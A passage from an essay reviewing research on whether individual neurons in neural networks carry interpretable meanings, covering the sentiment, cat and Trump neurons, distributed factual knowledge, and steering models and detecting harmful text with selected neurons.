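Neurons in real models seem to share work in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, they might include neurons for France, towers and capital cities. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed across many neurons but still readable, a combination people in the older debate tended to overlook. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons even for the choice between a singular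 and a plural verb.

The two strands of evidence therefore affect different parts of the old claims. Donnelly and Roegiest showed that a probe could work without the sentiment neuron, but they did not find that the neuron had a second meaning. Their result would be the same if the neuron responded only to sentiment.

The surveys of neurons are weak evidence about any particular famous neuron, because researchers picked the famous ones as the best of thousands. If only 1.7% of the sentiment model's 4,096 units were interpretable, that would still be about 70 units, and the sentiment neuron could easily be one of them. The low figures from 2023 undermined the idea that such neurons are typical. The figures from 2026 support that idea again for the feed-forward neurons of some recent transformers, but they don't change the cat neuron's accuracy of 74.8%.

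They also use a looser standard than readers of the old headlines would expect. Cammarata allows a neuron's "one main job" to have offshoots, and he counts "Make America Great Again" hats and people connected with Trump as part of a Trump neuron's job. The CLIP paper had already described its neurons this way, comparing them to topics. By this standard the Trump neuron has a single meaning, although its firing doesn't prove that a picture shows Trump.

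The new research is most encouraging about neurons' causal role. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on what made them fire and what they added to the output, then used the neurons' vectors to steer language models. This extends Radford and colleagues' clamping of the sentiment neuron, and it worked about as well as steering methods that need training. When used as detectors, the chosen neurons generally found harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.
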